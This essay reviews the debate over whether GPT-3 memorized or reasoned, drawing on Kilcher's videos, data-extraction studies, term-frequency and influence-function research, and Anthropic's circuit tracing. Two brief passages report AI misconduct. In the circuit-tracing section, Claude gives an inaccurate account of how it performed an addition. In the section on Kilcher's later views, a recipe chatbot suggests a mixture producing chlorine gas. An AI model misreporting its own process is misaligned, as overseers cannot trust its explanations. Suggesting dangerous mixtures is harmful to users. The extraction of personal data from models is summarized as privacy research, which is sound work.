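Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, looked for failures in GPT-3. OpenAI refused them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 tests. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

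They also call these totals "essentially meaningless", and they are right, because nobody can get a failure rate for GPT-3 from this list of prompts. They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones it handled well without recording how many. The list also contains near-duplicates.

The individual failures are more useful. In one prompt, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks OK, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When the prompt used bleach instead of grape juice, GPT-3 wrote that you ended up in the hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. GPT-3 seems to have followed the pattern of a poisoning story even though the grape juice prompt contained no poison, which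 is a good example of what interpolation would produce.

But the prompt does read like a poisoning story, and GPT-3 is meant to continue text plausibly. A human writer might also assume that something was wrong with the juice, to explain why the prompt mentions the cold. The results also depended on the settings. In one test, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable token, its solution was to saw the door in half. With some randomness, its solution was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In a question about where a child was born, the first setting gave the right answer and the random one didn't. A single failure shows that GPT-3 is unreliable, which was worth showing in the summer of 2020, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge or could never use it.

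### The special with Marcus, Saba and Leahy

Kilcher discussed these questions with Leahy several times that autumn. He co-hosted *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020), released on 1 November with Leahy as the guest. The chapter list in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* shows nearly nine minutes on whether GPT-3 is intelligent, followed by 50 seconds on the scaling hypothesis. A week later the two appeared together again in *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020).

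Kilcher, Scarfe and Keith Duggar hosted Machine Learning Street Talk's *#031 WE GOT ACCESS TO GPT-3!* two episodes later. It came out after 8 November and no later than 25 December 2020. The guests were Marcus, Leahy and Walid Saba, a language researcher critical of purely statistical methods. By then the hosts had spent some time using GPT-3. The video version runs almost four hours.

The chapter list in Machine Learning Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!* shows 26 minutes with Marcus and nearly an hour with Leahy. One of Leahy's chapters is titled "Is interpolated stuff new?" The question matters for Kilcher's explanation because blending two stored sentences can produce one that nobody has written before, so an interpolated answer isn't necessarily a copy.

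Another of Leahy's chapters includes the phrase "pattern matching is Turing complete". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. Some systems that only find and replace patterns have this property, so the fact that a system only matches patterns isn't enough to rule out reasoning. Their Turing completeness doesn't show that GPT-3 reasons, since GPT-3 had a limited context window and a fixed amount of computation for each token.

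The hosts also spent more than half an hour trying prompts, including the trophy-and-suitcase example and some scrambled words. Kilcher, Scarfe and Saba gave the closing statements.

### How much influence the video had

Kilcher's review had a large audience and was first on Lambda's list of videos, ahead of the June podcast. But the written pieces that Lambda recommended seem to have started more arguments. Lambda counted 207 Reddit comments on Li's overview, 200 Hacker News comments on Gwern's essay and 80 on nostalgebraist's criticism, while the podcast's Reddit thread had seven.

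The comments that Scarfe read on the podcast show that viewers responded to the video and that the hosts thought the responses worth discussing, but not how many viewers came to share Kilcher's explanation. In Avoid Boring People's *Doctor GPT-3*, a newsletter from the period of excitement over GPT-3 demos, the writer credits "Yannic on youtube" with pointing out OpenAI's data-collection mistake and the cost of retraining. That information comes from the paper and has nothing to do with interpolation.

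Some people, including Leahy and Gwern, did report changing their minds in 2020, and they credited GPT-3 or OpenAI's paper. One commenter replying to Nostalgebraist went from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up, and from about 20% to 30% that some form of transformative AI was less than five years away. The blogger Bill Benzon recommended the later special in New Savanna's *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020), especially a discussion between Scarfe and Duggar about pattern matching and reasoning. Benzon wrote that the video "confirms my belief that we don't have a useful framework" for thinking about minds and machines.

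## Later evidence on memorization and reasoning, and Kilcher's later views

About half a year after the GPT-3 paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a language model can store some of its training text word for word. They recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs, computer code and 128-bit identifiers. Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, was one of Carlini's co-authors.

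The identifiers matter most of these for Kilcher's explanation. A 128-bit identifier is more or less a random number with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so seeing thousands of others doesn't help in guessing one. GPT-2 can't have produced the identifiers by blending similar examples, so it must have stored them. Interpolation therefore can't explain everything a language model does, because some of it is memorization.

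Each of these sequences appeared in only one training document. Leahy had argued in 2020 that GPT-3 must have learned some concepts from a single example, because it had information about things that probably appeared only once in its training data. The findings of Carlini and colleagues suggest a more mundane possibility, that the model may have memorized the text. One document can still mean several exposures, because a string can repeat within a document and training can pass over the document several times. Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, which is consistent with Li's suspicion about GPT-3's weights.

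They recovered only a tiny share of GPT-2's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) puts the verified text at about 0.00001%, or one part in ten million. This is a minimum, since GPT-2 may have produced other copied text that nobody could match to a source. Later work found more, but *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) still describes it as settled that models memorize "portions, but not all" of their training data.

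Kilcher reviewed the GPT-2 study on 26 December 2020 in his video *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models (Paper Explained)*. In the video's description, he warns of serious security and privacy implications for models like GPT-3. He spent six minutes on a chapter titled "Weights for Patterns & Weights for Memorization", which is similar to Gwern's view that a large network does some memorization and some pattern learning.

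### Common numbers and rare ones

Verbatim copying explains little of GPT-3's arithmetic, because the model got most three-digit sums right although very few of them appeared in its training text. To find out whether similar sums had helped, researchers needed a model whose training text was public. EleutherAI, Leahy's volunteer group, had released several such models. Its largest at the time, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights and was trained on 800 gigabytes of text that the group had also released.

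Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in that text. They then asked GPT-J to add or multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second no higher than 50, with 5,000 problems for each operation. Their main measure was GPT-J's accuracy on the tenth of first numbers that were most common in the training text, minus its accuracy on the tenth that were least common. This gap should be near zero for a model that applies a general procedure, because multiplying by 23 works the same way as multiplying by 24.

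| Task | Examples in prompt | Average accuracy | Gap, common minus rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition, with "#" for "plus" | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 points |
| Multiplication, with "#" for "times" | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 points |

In multiplication, the gap rose to 89.9 points with two examples when the researchers counted how often the first number and the correct answer appeared within a few words of each other. GPT-J must have been right at least 89.9% of the time on the most common combinations and at most 10.1% of the time on the rarest. Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the training text on the order of millions of times.

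Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply by, which probably explains part of the gap. But GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, neither of which is round. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference, and they say other factors may be involved.

The rows with "#" bear on what prompt examples do. In these tests, GPT-J had to work out from the examples that the symbol meant "plus" or "times". It added well when the prompt used the word "plus", but with sixteen worked examples of "#" it reached only 26.2% accuracy. If examples taught the model a rule, they should have helped more. If they filter what the model has already absorbed, a familiar word should work much better than an unfamiliar symbol, and it did. However, GPT-J had about a thirtieth of GPT-3's weights, and a larger model might have picked up the meaning of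 "#" more easily.

GPT-J did seem to have a general rule for one task, converting decades to years. With two examples, it was right 76.5% of the time and had a gap of 38.8 points, based here on how often the number and the word "decade" occurred together. With eight examples, it was right 99.6% of the time and the gap disappeared. The task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, which GPT-J could evidently do for any number. The researchers acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task and missed an effect.

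They also criticize the GPT-3 paper's own checks. Brown and colleagues had searched for exact sums and for runs of 13 matching words, but accuracy in the EleutherAI models varied with how often single numbers appeared in the training data. This study supports the interpolation account better than the others discussed here. However, the evidence is a correlation in small models, and a person who had practiced the twelve times table more than the seventeen times table would also be more accurate on the twelves.

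### Which documents an answer depends on

Retraining a model without the passages that resemble a prompt, the direct test that was out of reach for GPT-3, is still far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result of such a test with a technique called influence functions:

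influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

*L*(*x*) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇*L*(*x*) measures how that loss changes with each weight, which determines how training on the document adjusts the weights. **H** describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇*L*(*x*) by the inverse of **H** gives an estimate of where the weights would settle if the document counted for slightly more. ∇*f* measures how sensitive the log-probability of a particular answer is to each weight. A score of 1 means that the document raised that log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

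The researchers applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They put 40 factual questions to each model, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that took some working, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The models wrote out their steps. Ranking every training document for even one question would have cost about as much as training the model, so the study used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents:

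| Answer found among the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Those documents were available to the model in training but had little influence on what it wrote. If the sample hadn't contained such answers, their absence from the influential documents would prove little.

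The influential documents for the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, despite the different numbers. This pattern didn't hold across different kinds of problems, and it mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

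This counts against the narrow version of interpolation, in which a model blends stored answers to similar questions. It doesn't rule out a looser version, in which a model blends stored methods. Ruis and colleagues describe their models as combining procedural knowledge from documents that do a similar kind of reasoning, and someone who likes the filter metaphor could accept that description. The researchers used only kinds of problems that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so the study doesn't show how far the methods extend to unfamiliar cases.

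The calculation also leaves out the attention layers and the later fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents that mattered more, but they think this is unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, which seems right.

A more recent study, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), changed the training instead of analyzing it afterwards. It trained models on abstract, structured data before giving them ordinary language, code or mathematics. The models then learned better from the ordinary material in several areas, including at larger model sizes. The abstract data contained no facts about the world and no answers to later test questions, so stored answers can't explain the benefit. The models must have learned ways of handling information that they could reuse on different material. A model trained only on web text, as GPT-3 mostly was, may not acquire the same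 skills to the same degree.

### How a model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked inside a finished model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network and traced which of its components contributed to an answer. According to Coconote's *Understanding the Biology of Language Models* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the work, the stand-in imitates the output of each layer with a small number of active features but leaves the attention layers as they are. The researchers were therefore partly tracing an approximation of Claude.

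Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which isn't what the researchers had found inside it.

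This is hard to classify as either memorization or reasoning. The last-digit path works like a memorized table, the same one children learn, but the table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and it applies to sums the model has never seen. By the definition used in the GPT-3 debate, the model's method is a general procedure for short numbers, even though no one would teach it.

It may also be less reliable for longer numbers, because the estimate has to narrow the total down to about ten possible values. Adding two-digit numbers, whose sum is at most 198, takes a precision of about one part in 20, while adding five-digit numbers takes about one part in 20,000. A model that relied on these two paths alone would do very well on short sums and badly on long ones, as GPT-3 did. This is only a guess about GPT-3, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model released four years later.

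Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude chains facts together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that it depended on the intermediate step. But Claude also linked Dallas directly to Austin by word association, so the original answer came partly from two-step reasoning and partly from the sort of association that skeptics had in mind in 2020.

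In the TWIML AI interview *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, one of the researchers describes how Claude plans its rhymes by choosing a word such as "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. A model trained to predict the next token can evidently prepare for tokens much further ahead.

Kilcher covered the Anthropic work in two videos, on 5 April and 3 May 2025. He introduces *On the Biology of a Large Language Model (Part 2)* as "an in-depth look" at what he calls a blog post, and he does not evaluate the work in his description.

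### Kilcher on progress after GPT-3

Kilcher didn't consistently take either side in these years. In June 2023 he challenged a paper claiming that GPT-4 had solved 100% of a set of exercises from MIT. The episode notes in *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)* list chapters on unsolvable questions and on duplicates. Both are good reasons to doubt the result, since a perfect score on a set that includes unsolvable questions points to bad grading, and duplicates let a model copy an answer that it should have to work out. Later that year, though, he attacked coverage of a recipe chatbot that had suggested a mixture producing chlorine gas, calling the coverage "a prime example of intellectual dishonesty of journalists and AI critics".

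His choice of papers followed the field's shift away from simply making models larger. In October 2024 he reviewed a paper arguing that using more computation when a model answers can improve results more than adding weights. Two weeks later he reviewed one on the limits of language models' mathematical reasoning. In January 2025 he explained DeepSeekMath, which used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. These choices don't show what he expected from scaling.

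He was much blunter in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, saying in a video that "The era of boundary-breaking advancements is over." frontpage reproduces a discussion of the video on the forum Hacker News. The discussion's original title set off an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a person can. A moderator replaced the title with Kilcher's sentence, which they considered representative of the video, and added a question mark.

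One commenter thought that rapid improvement was the observed trend, so anyone predicting its end needed strong evidence, and told the others to recall what would have surprised them in 2020. Another replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever says AGI is coming. Both have a point, but Kilcher's sentence was about the pace of progress, not about whether AGI is coming, so the first commenter's rule fits it better.

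Many others shared Kilcher's view at the time. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that the gains from making models bigger had faltered after GPT-4 and that companies had turned to improving their existing models. He compared making models bigger to building a car, and improving existing models to souping it up.

According to *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026*, Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but called them "alien tools" two months later. Models were soon completing software tasks that take a professional a full day. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon.

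In 2026, AI systems also proved major open results in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Kilcher's statement about the end of boundary-breaking advancements.

### What the new systems add

The systems that produced the proofs of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size, so the proofs are not good evidence about how GPT-3 worked. GPT-3 learned only by predicting existing text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics, a program can often check the result, so the model can learn from solutions that no person wrote down. Interpolating between human texts is a poor description of this part of the training.

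The other addition is time to think, which Karpathy had said GPT-3 lacked. A newer model can write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, and each token takes another run through the network. The model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Both additions take a lot of computation. On OpenAI's chart for o1, its first model of this kind, a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%. Extra computation at the time of use raised scores roughly twice as fast, and a hundredfold increase in it commonly takes a model from about 20% to 80% on such tests. The same improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much.

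These are still gains from scaling, and they support Gwern's general expectation that more computation would keep producing new abilities. They are weaker evidence for the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that developers only need to train larger versions of the same network on more data. GPT-3 had neither reinforcement learning nor time to work through a problem before answering, so a critic could have been right about how it answered in 2020 and still badly wrong about what its successors would do.
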